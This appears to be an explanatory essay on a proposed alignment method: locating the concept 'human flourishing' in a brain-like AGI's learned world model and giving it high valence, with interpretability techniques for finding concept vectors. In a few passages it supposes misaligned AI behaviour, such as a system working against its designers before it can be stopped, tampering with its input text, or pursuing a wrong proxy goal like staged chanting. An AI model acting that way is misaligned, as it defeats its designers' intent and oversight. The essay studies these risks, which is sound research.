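# Finding a Valued Concept in an AI's World Model Through Its Name or Definition

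## The proposal to point an AI at a value by naming it

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that have the motivations their designers intend. In one proposal, the designers let a system learn about the world until it understands ordinary speech, find the internal activity that occurs when it meets a phrase such as "human flourishing", and then alter the system so that it values whatever that activity stands for. They don't have to define flourishing, because the system has already formed some idea of it.

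Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, published the proposal in 2023 as a plan for a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns roughly the way a brain does. Such a machine, as he defines it, could do every intelligent thing that people and societies can do. Much of the evidence about words and concepts inside machines comes from large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models work on different principles from a brain-like AGI, so applying that evidence to Byrnes's case requires some care.

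### Brain-like AGI

"Brain-like" here refers to learning within one lifetime, not to evolution. In *Two subsystems*, the third post of his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022, revised 2026), Byrnes sorts the parts of the brain by whether they learn from scratch. He says more than 90 percent of the brain does, including the cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum. These regions start out producing something close to noise and become useful through experience. In the hypothalamus and brainstem, the genome instead specifies particular reactions to particular situations. For example, being cold causes goosebumps, and being short of food makes eating rewarding and slows growth.

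The innate part also trains the learning part, mainly through reward. In an example Byrnes admits is oversimplified, a squirrel's brainstem gives reward for burying nuts and a human's gives reward for gaining status, so their broadly similar cortexes learn very different things.

The cortex learns a world model, the body of knowledge that the system uses to predict and imagine what happens. The world model consists of concepts, reusable units that each stand for a kind of thing, property or situation. It doesn't favour any outcome over another on its own, so the system also needs valence, a learned positive or negative value that it assigns to each thought. Byrnes places thoughts roughly in the cortex and valence roughly in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deeper in the brain. The system chooses what to do by repeating a loop in which a thought comes up and the system pursues or drops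 it depending on its valence.

Machine learning researchers call this general design model-based reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learner adjusts its behaviour to obtain reward, a number computed by code. A model-based one also plans by predicting where an action would lead. Many of these systems contain a critic, a component that learns to estimate future reward, and Byrnes uses "valence" to mean the critic's estimate. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of his work in 2025, he writes that brain-like AGI has somewhat more in common with the programs that learned Atari games and Go in the 2010s than with the language models of the 2020s.

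He also guesses there that language-model training will level off before it reaches AGI by his definition, though he grants that it had not done so yet. If he is wrong, the plan may never be used on the kind of AI it was designed for. The problem of finding a value inside a learned system would remain, in a somewhat different form.

### Entries without names

A designer of such a machine writes the code that computes reward and can put anything in it. But the world model is learned, and nobody labels its contents. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes describes them as a vast number of entries like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". One of those patterns may be the concept of debt, but nobody could tell that from its number or position, and a second system trained from a different random start would presumably store the concept somewhere else.

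A designer can easily reward some things but has no idea how to reward others. Sugar on the tongue is easy, because the brainstem has its own taste-processing region, separate from the taste area of the cortex, and a robot could carry a chemical sensor. The rule "if sugar, give reward" refers to a signal whose meaning the designer fixed in advance. But in "if this increases human flourishing, give reward", the condition refers to nothing, since no variable in the program has that name and no sensor detects it.

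Several of Byrnes's examples show how evolution solved the same problem. Mice run from an expanding dark blob overhead, which is often a bird. The genome can't connect that reaction to the mouse's visual cortex, because which cortical neurons will encode expanding blobs, if any do, depends on what the mouse learns. Instead, the genome builds a cruder detector in the brainstem and connects the reaction to that.

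A more roundabout solution exists for things an animal has to learn about. Goslings follow whatever mother-like object they saw between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, the thirteenth post of the series, Byrnes sketches how this might work, as an exercise and without much confidence in the biology. A crude innate detector fires at anything vaguely mother-like. While the window is open, its signal trains a learned predictor to respond to whatever the gosling is seeing. Training then stops, and the predictor continues to respond to the look of one particular goose. Byrnes calls such a predictor a thought assessor. It scores a thought on one quality and learns from labels that come from outside the world model. The predictor can be no better than its labels, and goslings have imprinted on boots and boxes.

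It's hard to think of a crude detector for human flourishing, but a very simple program can detect the *words* "human flourishing" in a soundtrack or transcript. For a programmer, the phrase is about as easy to detect as sugar, and unlike sugar, it should activate the right concept in any system that understands English. I think this is most of the appeal of using a name.

Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain works this way. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a sympathetic account for general readers, describes the theory as "far from validated in its details". It does cite some support, including a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, about where Byrnes's theory would put evolution's specific instructions. But Byrnes reports in *New version of "Intro to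 Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) that most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, would deny that the cortex learns from scratch. If they are right, the brain may have a built-in way to pick out some concepts. That wouldn't help a designer much, because a machine that starts from random settings has nothing like this built in.

### From loving the moon to valuing flourishing

Byrnes introduces his plan with a thought experiment in which the person you most admire tells you that the moon is wonderful, and this makes an enormous impression on you. You start gazing at the moon. You might collect moon-themed trading cards or volunteer for a NASA mission, and if a supervillain planned to blow the moon up, you would want to stop him. All of these behaviours follow from your concept of the moon acquiring a high valence, without anyone training you in each one separately.

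The rest follows because thoughts have parts. As a simple model, Byrnes suggests that the valence of a thought is a weighted average of the valences of the concepts in it:

$V \approx w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_n v_n$

Here each $v$ is the valence of one concept, and each $w$ is that concept's share of the thought, which depends on what the thinker attends to. The thought of a moon poster on a wall contains "the moon", "poster on a wall" and perhaps "white circle on a black background". If "the moon" makes up half the thought and its valence rises from 0 to 10, the valence of the whole thought rises by 5, and buying the poster starts to look attractive.

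The supervillain is a problem for this formula because the thought of blowing up the moon also contains the moon, so the formula by itself would make the explosion appealing. Byrnes answers that this thought has two steps, the moon present and then absent, and that the brain responds to the change between them. He connects this to temporal-difference learning, in which a system learns from the difference between successive estimates of value, but says he is still unsure of the details. The plan needs something like this to be true, because an agent that merely enjoyed thoughts that contain flourishing would have no particular reason to protect flourishing.

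Assigning a valence to the moon is odd. An action can be good because one can do it, and a state of the world can be good because one can try to bring it about, but the moon is neither an action nor a state of the world. People assign it a valence anyway, even after noticing the oddity, because a chain of reasons for doing something has to end in a thought that simply seems good. Byrnes believes that the ability to value bare concepts is part of the brain's learning algorithm, and he thinks it at least plausible that future AGIs will share it.

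The plan would give a machine a new value much as the admired person gave one to the moon-lover. First, the designers train the system as if they cared only about capability, until it has learned much of language and, with it, the concept of human flourishing. They must then intervene after the system understands the phrase but before it becomes willing and able to work against them. Byrnes hopes there will be a gap between those two points. Keeping the system isolated might widen the gap, as might an early stage in which it only watches and predicts.

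Next the designers look for the activity that goes with the phrase, perhaps by playing the system videos and recording which units are active when somebody says "human flourishing". In *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes*, Seth Herd, a colleague of Byrnes, suggests a slight variation, which is to ask the system to think about human flourishing and then freeze it. Before trusting the result, Byrnes wants further checks on when those units are active and what they connect to. These checks fall under interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks.

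He is otherwise rather sceptical of relying on interpretability for safety. A world model may have millions of entries that each take careful study, some may be impossible to describe, and the model keeps changing as the system learns. Developers who keep pausing to inspect it may also fall behind a firm that doesn't. The plan avoids part of this difficulty because the designers need to find only one entry, but it doesn't solve the problem of the model changing.

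The designers then edit the valences. Herd describes them setting high weights on the connections from the active units to the critic, so that thoughts containing the concept score very well.

The system would still value everything else it had learned to like, so Byrnes first suggests setting every other valence to zero. In principle, the system could still do useful things such as recharging its battery. The thought of recharging would score zero by itself, but "I'll recharge, and so eventually increase human flourishing" contains the valued concept and scores above zero. Unlike an omniscient planner, a real one probably couldn't work out the connection to flourishing every time it needed to do something useful, and Byrnes thinks it would need some valence attached directly to useful habits as a shortcut. He therefore proposes letting the old valences decay gradually while the ordinary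 learning process assigns new ones. If keeping a to-do list turns out to serve flourishing, the list acquires some valence of its own, though less than flourishing has. How the system would then behave is a separate and much harder question.

Byrnes regards "human flourishing" as a placeholder, but he picked it because he thinks the target should be a single chunk in the world model with fairly direct links to situations one could recognise. He contrasts it with "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. When he looks for things in his own mind that resemble that notion, he finds philosophical blog posts and thought experiments. The activity for "I am being helpful" is hard to find for a different reason. One would have to catch the machine being sincerely helpful, which looks the same from outside as pretending. In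 his *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes similarly says that he doesn't know how to install complicated goals stated in ordinary language, and that the targets he has ideas for are mostly simple, concrete, easy to check on the spot or tied to people's feelings.

### Choosing a goal instead of training one in

If an AI can follow speech, it must already have something that functions as the concept. People talk about flourishing, and a system that couldn't represent what they meant would predict their words poorly. The designers get the concept as a by-product of training they would have done anyway.

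Herd has generalised this into an argument for a family of plans that he calls "goals selected from learned knowledge". In each plan, the system first learns by whatever method works best, and the designers then choose a goal from what it has learned. The family includes Byrnes's plan and Herd's own proposal to give agents built on language models their goals as plain sentences. It also includes alignment researcher John Wentworth's suggestion to find the part of a trained network that represents its goal and redirect it to the network's representation of what people want.

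The usual alternative is to reward good behaviour and hope that the right goal forms. Herd explains his doubts about this by imagining that you want to teach "kindness" to an alien with whom you share no language. You could show it many examples of people helping each other, and Herd compares reward training to having only these examples. The alien might get the idea, or it might settle on something close but wrong, such as "charity" with a negative connotation. If you could read its mind, you could wait until it was thinking about kindness and signal "that!". If it knew some of your language, you could use the word and add others to explain it.

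The comparison makes naming look slightly easier than it is. Someone who signals "that!" must already know which of the alien's thoughts is about kindness, and knowing this is most of the difficulty. Still, the two methods do differ in how much they have to convey. A reward is a single number for how well things went. A system that learns by prediction can compare its guess with everything that happened next, so each mistake gives it far more information, and Herd expects it to form richer concepts as a result. A designer who selects among those concepts has to indicate one of them, rather than get it built through reward.

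The contrast may be less sharp than Herd makes it. If a system already has rich concepts when reward training begins, the training may mostly strengthen some of them. Reward training would then also select goals from learned knowledge, though the designers would have less control over which ones.

Herd also argues that these plans are practical, because they suit kinds of AI that people are likely to build anyway and add little to the cost (he calls this having low "taxes"). Developers would have to stop training when the system understands people fairly well but can't yet escape. Herd thinks this is achievable because deep networks have so far improved at a fairly predictable rate. He is less sure that a goal chosen in this way would last in a system that keeps learning and can modify itself. He had found no convincing argument that the plans would fail, but he still vaguely estimated the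 chance of catastrophe at around 50 percent, because many other things could go wrong.

### What Byrnes expects of the plan

Byrnes has never claimed much for the idea. In 2023 he wrote that he wanted a plan with strong reasons to expect success, and that this wasn't one, though he also had no strong reason to think it would fail. It was the least bad plan he knew, and the one he would suggest if somebody published a working algorithm for brain-like AGI the next day. He hoped it would lead to a future much better than the present, though not the best one possible. He expected any developer of such an AGI to think of the plan almost immediately. Herd thinks people will probably try something like it, which is a reason to examine it even for those who would never recommend it.

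He has since come to think less of the proposal. At the end of 2025 he wrote that it had severe and perhaps unsolvable problems. It seemed to conflict with the fact that the machine would keep learning and meeting new kinds of situations, and he was uneasy about a motivation system so different from that of any creature that has ever lived. By 2026 he was "much more pessimistic" about it than about his main alternative, which is to give the machine something like human social instincts through its reward function.

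Yet replacing the 2023 plan with social instincts would still require locating concepts in an unlabeled world model. A machine with social instincts needs concepts of human emotions, and something outside the world model has to identify them. Byrnes tentatively leans towards letting the machine watch people until it forms such concepts, then having programmers find and label them. When the words "human flourishing" set off activity in a machine, is that activity its concept of people flourishing, or only something else associated with the words?

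## How a concept is read off from its name

In the first version of Byrnes's search, the designers play videos to the AI and record which units in its world model are active whenever a character says "human flourishing". Many units are active at those moments, and most have nothing to do with flourishing, because the AI is also processing the speaker's face, the room and whatever somebody said a moment earlier. Playing many clips helps, because faces and rooms differ between clips while the phrase stays the same. But every clip is a video of somebody speaking, so the units that represent video and speech are active as reliably as the units for flourishing. To tell them apart, the designers also need to record moments when nobody says the phrase.

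### Labelled videos

In Byrnes's second version, the designers train a thought assessor for flourishing. People or a program first label the moments in the videos when the assessor should respond. As the machine watches, training adjusts the assessor to bring its scores closer to these labels. Speech alone predicts the labels badly because people also speak in most of the unlabelled footage, so the assessor learns to give it little weight.

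The labels could mark the spoken phrase, good examples of flourishing, or both. Labelling the phrase takes almost no effort, but labelling examples takes human judgement about whether, say, a crowded wedding or a quiet afternoon on an allotment counts. Using both seems best. An assessor that has to respond to both a lecture on flourishing and a wedding where nobody mentions it will do well if it finds something the two have in common, and the concept of flourishing is a good candidate. But it could instead learn two unrelated patterns, one for the phrase and one for cheerful gatherings, and respond to either.

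None of these labels corrects for the training material all being video. A unit that is on whenever the machine watches a screen is on in both labelled and unlabelled moments, so the assessor could come to depend on it without making any extra errors in training. Nobody would find out until the machine looked at something real. Byrnes thinks it is particularly important for the machine to learn that the real world is real and videos aren't, which might take some training with a robot body.

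Once the machine is ready to act, the designers turn off the labelled videos and set the error signal to zero, which freezes the assessor. Byrnes isn't sure a frozen assessor would keep working as the world model grows, and suggests the machine may have to return to the videos from time to time.

Video also suits some targets better than others. A clip of Alice deceiving Bob can teach an assessor to recognise deception between other people, but Byrnes would want the machine to avoid deceiving anyone *itself*, and he has no reliable way to get the second from the first. This problem mostly doesn't arise with flourishing, because the designers want it for people in general.

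Byrnes's third version would train some 30,000 assessors, one for each word in the dictionary. Each would score whether the current thought relates to its word. He thinks even ten million assessors might add only 1 percent to the machine's computation. He also expects machine learning specialists to think of much better versions right away, such as ones that use language models to take account of context.

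He intends the dictionary assessors for monitoring. Their scores would go to the programmers and wouldn't affect the machine's goals, so a loose criterion is good enough. The thought of drawing an aardvark and the thought of spelling the word both have something to do with aardvarks, and a programmer who sees the score rise learns something useful in either case. The looseness would matter much more if the designers gave a high valence to everything that has something to do with flourishing.

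### A shared space for words and the world

All three versions search a world model that has already formed. Charlie Steiner, another writer on AI alignment, worked through a scheme that would change how the world model forms, so that any English description has a known place in it. He presented it as a post-mortem of an idea worth understanding despite its serious problems.

The scheme relies on encoders and decoders. An encoder is a network that compresses its input into a shorter list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space, and a decoder rebuilds the input from that list. Steiner would train one encoder and decoder on what the machine senses and another pair on text, with both pairs sharing the same space. The first pair would learn to rebuild scenes from their points, and the second would learn to do the same for sentences. The networks would also learn to turn scenes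 into sentences and back, using a smaller collection of scenes with descriptions.

A point in this space should represent the state of the world, not a raw picture. The sentence "The dog is behind the door" should be placed near the point for a room with a dog behind the door, even though no dog is visible. But each half would learn its own rules for what comes next, because what follows a sentence in a text is very different from what follows an event in the world.

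A designer could then type in "human values satisfied", perhaps adding words about friendship, love and learning. The text encoder would turn the description into a direction in the space, and the machine would choose actions that move the state of the world in that direction. Steiner hoped the space would contain enough common sense that a slightly wrong direction would do little harm. He thought this should have statistical consequences that someone could test.

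Steiner wanted to prevent a system from matching all its training examples with a concept no person would use. For example, an image classifier might learn to recognise dogs by the texture of their fur, and then misclassify a hairless dog or a fur coat. His remedy, "greedy reification", is training that actively encourages the system to form a concept for each word. Because people have the word "dog", the system should end up with a concept that picks out dogs. This assumes that ordinary vocabulary divides up the world in the right places for the purpose, and Steiner wasn't sure that it does.

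The scheme would probably work better for dogs than for human flourishing. Training on scenes and sentences separately could match the two in more than one way, and the scenes with descriptions are meant to select the match that people intend. Many scenes come with the word "dog" but few with "human flourishing", so the system would have to place that phrase mainly by its relations to other words. Steiner also worried that a machine with such a goal might tamper with the text it receives. The scheme would also be harder for developers to carry out than Byrnes's plan, because they would have to train the system in a particular way from the start.

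### Subtracting a baseline

No brain-like AGI exists to test this on, but researchers regularly look for concepts inside language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, the list has 4,096 entries. A concept vector is a list of the same length that researchers take to represent a concept. It can be pictured as a direction in a space with that many dimensions.

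Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used a short recipe that several other groups have since adapted. Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gave its Claude models the prompt "Tell me about {word}", with a word such as "dust" or "poetry" in the gap, and recorded the activations at the last token before the reply. He did the same for 100 baseline words and subtracted their average:

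$v_\ell(c) = h_\ell(c) - \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{b \in B} h_\ell(b)$

Here $h_\ell(c)$ is the list of activations that the word $c$ produces at layer $\ell$, $B$ is the set of baseline words, and $v_\ell(c)$ is the concept vector. Lindsey computed these vectors so that he could add them back into a model's activations and ask whether it noticed anything.

The reason for the subtraction is that activations for different words have a lot in common. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, who used these vectors to compare words with pictures, suggest thinking of each activation as the sum of a part that all words share and a part specific to the word, $h_\ell(c) = m_\ell + s_\ell(c)$. Putting this into the formula makes the shared part cancel:

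$v_\ell(c) = s_\ell(c) - \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{b \in B} s_\ell(b)$

This leaves the specific part for $c$, minus the average specific part of the baseline words. If those words are mostly unrelated, their specific parts point in different directions and mostly cancel out. With 100 unrelated words, the average would be about a tenth as long as a typical word's specific part.

Without the subtraction, almost any two words have similar activations. Suppose two words have activations (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), where the 10 is the shared part. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of whether two vectors point the same way, is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. For these two it is 0.99. Subtracting (10, 0, 0) from each leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have a similarity of 0.

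### A worked example

The same arithmetic applies to Byrnes's videos, and made-up numbers show how much the result depends on the baseline. Suppose the machine's activity has only three components, which respond to people flourishing, to someone speaking, and to being in a video. Averaged over many clips in which a character says "human flourishing", their values are 4, 3 and 2.

| | The thing | Someone speaking | Being in a video |
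|---|---|---|---|
| Clips with the phrase | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Silent clips | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Phrase minus silent clips** | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Clips of other speech | 0.2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| **Phrase minus other speech** | 3.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

A baseline of silent clips of landscapes and traffic removes the video component but leaves the whole speech component. Suppose the designers then make the machine value each thought by a score, calculated by multiplying each component of the thought by the matching entry in the vector and adding the results. The thought of people flourishing while nobody speaks, (4, 0, 0), scores 4 × 4 = 16. The thought of somebody talking about tax returns, (0, 3, 0), scores 9 although it has nothing to do with flourishing. The thought of somebody giving a talk about flourishing scores 25, which is more than the thought of flourishing itself.

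Clips of other people saying other things make a much better baseline because they contain nearly as much speech as the clips with the phrase. Flourishing is slightly above zero in them because some of the talk touches on people's lives going well. The vector is now (3.8, 0.2, 0). Flourishing in silence scores 15.2, and talk about flourishing scores only slightly more, at 15.8. Talk about tax returns scores just 0.6.

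The designers don't need to know which component is which. In a real network they would see thousands of numbers, each a mixture of many components, and the subtraction would work just as well on the mixtures as long as the components combine by addition. There is some reason to expect this in language models, where each part of a layer adds its own contribution to a running total for the token, as Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025) explain in *From Concepts to Components*. It might not hold in a brain-like AGI. Because the designers can't see the components, they also can't see which ones remain after the subtraction.

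### Choosing the baseline, the prompt and the layer

*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) used 50 baseline words, but the choice of words matters more than their number. Lindsey's list includes justice and courage, but most of its words are concrete nouns, such as desks and gondolas. Subtracting their average from the activations for "human flourishing" would leave in whatever marks a phrase as abstract, formal or approving. A list of phrases like "prosperity", "dignity" and "public health" would remove more of that. But if every phrase on the list were close to a synonym, the subtraction would also remove most of the concept, and the vector would represent only the difference between flourishing and, say, wellbeing.

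Subtracting the average vector for a list of words, even a well-chosen list, can leave unwanted content in a concept's vector. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, applied Lindsey's recipe to 500 concepts in Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, and compared the resulting vectors. A single direction accounted for 18.4 percent of the variation among them, which is a lot in a space with thousands of dimensions. One end of this direction was associated with words like "facts" and "knowledge" and the other with "confused" and "ambiguous", so it may represent something like confidence. Every concept has some position along this direction, and subtracting the average position leaves each concept's difference from that average. A vector for "human flourishing" could easily include a fair amount of vagueness that nobody meant to make the machine value.

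The prompt also matters. As Lindsey points out, the activations at the last token before the reply to "Tell me about dust" come from a model that is about to write about dust. The general readiness to write is common to all the words and cancels out, but the readiness to write about dust remains. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) instead used the prompt "Here is a word: {word}" and averaged the activations over the word's tokens. That prompt presents the word as a word, which seems worse for Byrnes's purpose because he wants what the word stands for.

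Ordinary sentences avoid both difficulties to some extent. One of several methods in *From Associations to Activations* (2026) for reading off a word is to average its activations over 50 sentences from a large collection of text. This is the closest of these methods to Byrnes's many clips, because the word appears while people are talking about other things. The researchers also tried asking "What is the meaning of the word {word}?", which draws attention back to the word.

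Where to look depends partly on the layer. In early layers, the information about a word is still mainly at its own tokens, because the model has not yet copied much of it to later ones. Wybitul and colleagues wanted to study early layers, so they gave their model the bare word and read the activations at its tokens. For a machine watching a video, the designers could record while the character is saying the phrase or a moment later. Recording later gives the machine time to process the phrase, but by then it may be predicting what the character will say next.

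Researchers usually pick the layer by trying many and keeping the one that works best. In Lindsey's main experiments, this was about two thirds of the way through the model, and Macar and colleagues settled on layer 37 of 62. But the best layer varies with the task. Another of Lindsey's experiments worked best slightly past the middle, and when Rubin and colleagues asked a model which of nine sentences they had disturbed, it did best if they had made the change at the first layer. Someone looking for the right activity to value has no score to maximise, as all these researchers did, because a layer where the vector reliably makes the model mention flourishing may not be the one that best represents flourishing.

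### What no baseline can remove

Suppose the toy machine has a fourth component, which responds to the sound or spelling of the words "human flourishing". It is 2 in every clip with the phrase and 0 in both silent clips and clips of other speech. Both subtractions therefore leave it at 2, and adding more baseline clips would not change that. The concept and its name always appear together in this data, so no comparison of clips with and without the phrase can separate them.

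Some of what comes with the phrase is easier to remove. People probably say "human flourishing" more often in philosophy seminars than in everyday conversation, and the designers can remove the effect of that setting by using other phrases from seminars as the baseline. They can't do the same for anything that accompanies only this phrase, such as its sound. If they average over ten names, including "people living good lives" and a few translations, each name's own sound shrinks to a tenth of its former strength. But a machine might also have a unit for people *talking about* flourishing, separate from its units for talking and for flourishing. That unit would be on for all ten names and off throughout the baseline, so it would remain at full strength. Lindsey acknowledges that his vectors may carry meanings besides the intended one, and recommends trying several different ways of obtaining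 them.

Removing it takes moments when the thing is there and its name isn't. For language models, researchers can collect texts that illustrate a concept, average their activations, and subtract the average for a contrasting set:

$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} h_\ell(p) - \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{n \in N} h_\ell(n)$

Here $P$ is the set of examples and $N$ is the contrasting set. Lindsey's formula is the special case where $P$ contains one prompt with the word in it and $N$ contains the baseline prompts. Hahami and colleagues also tried a version with 20 examples in each set.

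Anthropic used this approach to look for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote short stories about characters who feel each of 171 emotions, and the researchers fed the stories back in and recorded its activations. According to Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, the instructions forbade the model to use the emotion's name or any direct synonym. The researchers averaged the activations over the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average for the others. They then took a set of neutral dialogues, found the directions in which these varied most, and removed those directions from each emotion's vector:

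$v' = v - \sum_k (v \cdot u_k)\, u_k$

Each $u_k$ is one of those directions, with length 1. Subtracting a baseline removes only what the baseline texts share on average, but this step also removes the ways they differ from each other. It might therefore remove something like the direction that Macar and colleagues found. It could also remove part of the concept if the neutral texts vary in that respect too.

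Keeping an emotion's name out of the stories takes some effort. In a smaller replication whose stories Barenholtz used, the researcher discarded 493 of 1,300 generated texts, nearly all because they named an emotion. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) also raises the possibility that the vectors partly reflect how the model that wrote the stories tends to write. To check, the researchers had two open models each write nine stories per emotion, then ran both models on both sets.

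Examples of a concept also tend to share vocabulary. Stories about grief tend to use similar words, even if the word "grief" never appears. Barenholtz tested how much this matters with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to occur near. He averaged these lists over each story, ignoring word order, and could still tell twelve emotions apart quite well in stories that didn't name them (0.84 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A direction built only from the emotion's name achieved a substantial share of this performance. So a name and a set of examples can lead to overlapping directions in a system that records only which words occur near each other, and their agreement isn't enough to show that either direction represents the concept itself.

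## What the evoked activity might stand for

Byrnes raised the most obvious objection to his plan himself, in the question-and-answer section of the 2023 post that sets it out, *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*. When a character in a video says "human flourishing", certain units become active. How would the designers know that these units represent human flourishing, and not "person saying the words 'human flourishing'", or even a person saying them in a YouTube video?

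Byrnes agrees that this is a potential failure mode and hopes that developers would do more than pick the active units and press "Go". He wants interpretability checks to catch this mistake, but he doesn't say which findings would count as confirmation. That depends on what else the units could represent and what kind of mistake the designers would make by choosing the wrong ones.

### Failure modes A, B and C

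In the comments under the post, Byrnes gave the mistake a label while separating it from two others.

In failure mode A, the designers attach a high valence to a concept that is wrong from the human point of view. For example, a machine that values people saying "human flourishing" might fill a stadium with people chanting the phrase, and this would be the result it intended.

In failure mode B, the machine acts on its short-term preferences, and the result is bad by its long-term ones. For example, a machine that values flourishing but also likes finishing tasks might release a medicine before the trials are over.

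In failure mode C, the machine has suitable long-term preferences but acts against them out of ignorance or confusion. For example, it might ruin the fishery a whole district lives on by draining a marsh to get rid of malaria.

Byrnes sees no real human analogy for failure mode A, because there is no designer whose intention a person's preferences could fail to match. A commenter had suggested bodybuilders who inject synthol, an oil that makes an arm look bigger without adding muscle. They seem to value the wrong thing, since bodybuilding is supposedly about building muscle. Byrnes replied, "Says who?" If somebody wants giant, weird-looking arms, a friend might call the preference unwise, but it doesn't go against any designer's intention.

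The commenter doubted that the three labels are really distinct. Suppose you buy a burrito because you expect to enjoy it, and you do, but then you spend four hours in the bathroom. You might have put the short term ahead of the long term, lacked information, or valued the wrong thing, and the commenter saw no clear way to choose between these descriptions.

There may not be one for a person. The labels are more useful for a machine, because the failures need different remedies. If someone tells the machine about the fishery in time, it will change its plan. But if someone tells the stadium machine that its designers meant something else by "human flourishing", it only learns a fact about its designers and has no reason to act on it.

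The burrito eater also gets a correction when being ill produces negative reward and the burrito loses its appeal. The machine wouldn't, because Byrnes deliberately left continuing correction out of his plan, in which the designers set the valence once. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he describes a more realistic version where the programmers prevent the valence of flourishing from ever fading and any other valence from rivalling it. That would protect whichever concept they had found, whether it was flourishing or "person saying the words".

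### Six candidates

Suppose a character in a film says, "Nobody in this town ever cared about human flourishing." A viewer who follows the sentence registers the sound of the phrase, the speaker, the topic and the townspeople's indifference. The scene may contain no flourishing. The activity that the phrase evokes could therefore stand for at least six things.

| Candidate | Definition | Example |
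|---|---|---|
| The word form | A sequence of sounds or letters | The phrase in a crossword grid |
| Someone saying it | An event in which a person utters that sequence | A lecturer speaking the phrase at the start of a talk |
| The topic | What a conversation or text is about, in whatever words | A dull committee meeting on how to measure national wellbeing |
| A belief or attitude | What somebody believes, hopes or fears about flourishing | A father silently hoping that his daughter's life goes well |
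| The general concept | Flourishing as a kind, with no particular person in mind | The thought that people rarely flourish without friends |
| A particular instance | A case of somebody flourishing, whether or not anyone names it | A retired couple enjoying their garden and their grandchildren |

The designers want the general concept, because a machine that valued one instance, such as a retired couple in their garden, might look after that couple and neglect everyone else. But they also want instances to activate the concept, so it should be active when the machine thinks about the couple. If it were active only during conversations about what makes a life good, it would be hard to distinguish from a representation of that topic.

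The choice matters because, as Byrnes writes in *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* (revised 2026), the mind naturally starts planning to make an idea happen when that idea has positive valence. If the idea is "eating candy", the mind plans how to get candy, and if it is "person saying the words", the mind plans how to get people to say the words.

The activity may correspond to more than one row of the table. A person who hears "the moon" notices a voice and also thinks of the moon, and a machine that understands speech presumably does something similar, so the designers will likely find a mixture. Any of the candidates can also be combined with a setting, such as Byrnes's "in a YouTube video", so the machine might represent people flourishing *on a screen*.

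Even the right candidate may not have clear boundaries. Byrnes expects the machine's concept to be "a not-terribly-coherent bundle of pattern-match associations". That bundle could easily include associations with speeches, books and committees. A learned world model need not have a separate unit for each row.

### Use and mention

Philosophers' standard distinction between using a word and mentioning it covers part of this. A speaker uses a word to talk about the thing it names, and mentions it to talk about the word itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) gives the examples "Jim went to Paris", which is about a person, and "'Jim' has three letters", which is about his name.

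Substituting a phrase with the same meaning shows the difference. "'Bachelor' has eight letters" is true, but it becomes false if "unmarried man" replaces "bachelor". Similarly, "human flourishing" has sixteen letters and "people living good lives" doesn't, though for most purposes either phrase could describe what the designers want.

It is hard to draw an exact boundary between using a word and mentioning it. Quotation marks aren't a reliable test, because on some theories a speaker can mention a word without quoting it. A speaker can also use and mention the same words at once. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, "Quine said that quotation 'has a certain anomalous feature'", the speaker reports both what the philosopher W. V. Quine thought and which words he chose.

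Speech has no obvious equivalent of quotation marks, so a program that searches soundtracks for the phrase would treat "I want human flourishing for this town" and "'Human flourishing' is a phrase I can't stand" alike. The designers could go through the clips and remove those where the speaker is talking about the phrase itself. There probably wouldn't be many, since most people who say it are talking about flourishing.

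Removing the clips that mention the phrase rather than use it wouldn't answer the objection. Use and mention differ in what the speaker is talking about, but in both cases the machine receives a clip of a person saying the words. A speaker can also use the phrase when no one is flourishing, as in "There is no human flourishing in this prison." The remaining clips would still contain the phrase, the speakers, the topic and people's attitudes, often without showing an instance of flourishing.

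### Vehicle and content

The worry so far has been that the designers might choose activity with the wrong content. People easily confuse this with a much more general worry, that a machine can only ever value what goes on inside it, however carefully the designers choose. As an argument, it might run like this:

1. The machine chooses between plans by the valence of its thoughts.
2. The valence of a thought depends only on which units are active inside the machine.
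3. A machine that chooses by an internal quantity wants that quantity to be high.
4. So the machine wants its flourishing units to be active, and doesn't want people to flourish.

If the argument worked, looking for the right units would be pointless, because every row of the table would produce a machine that wants to stimulate itself. It would also follow that nobody has ever cared about the moon, since people choose by means of brain activity. The first two premises are roughly true of Byrnes's design, but the third is mistaken.

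Philosophers of mind separate the vehicle of a representation from its content. Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, defines the vehicle as a physical state or structure that has causal powers and produces behaviour. The content is what that state represents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's introduction for people who study neural networks, applies the distinction to a program that classifies images. The content might be a dog's head, and the vehicle might be the activation of some unit or a direction in the space of activations.

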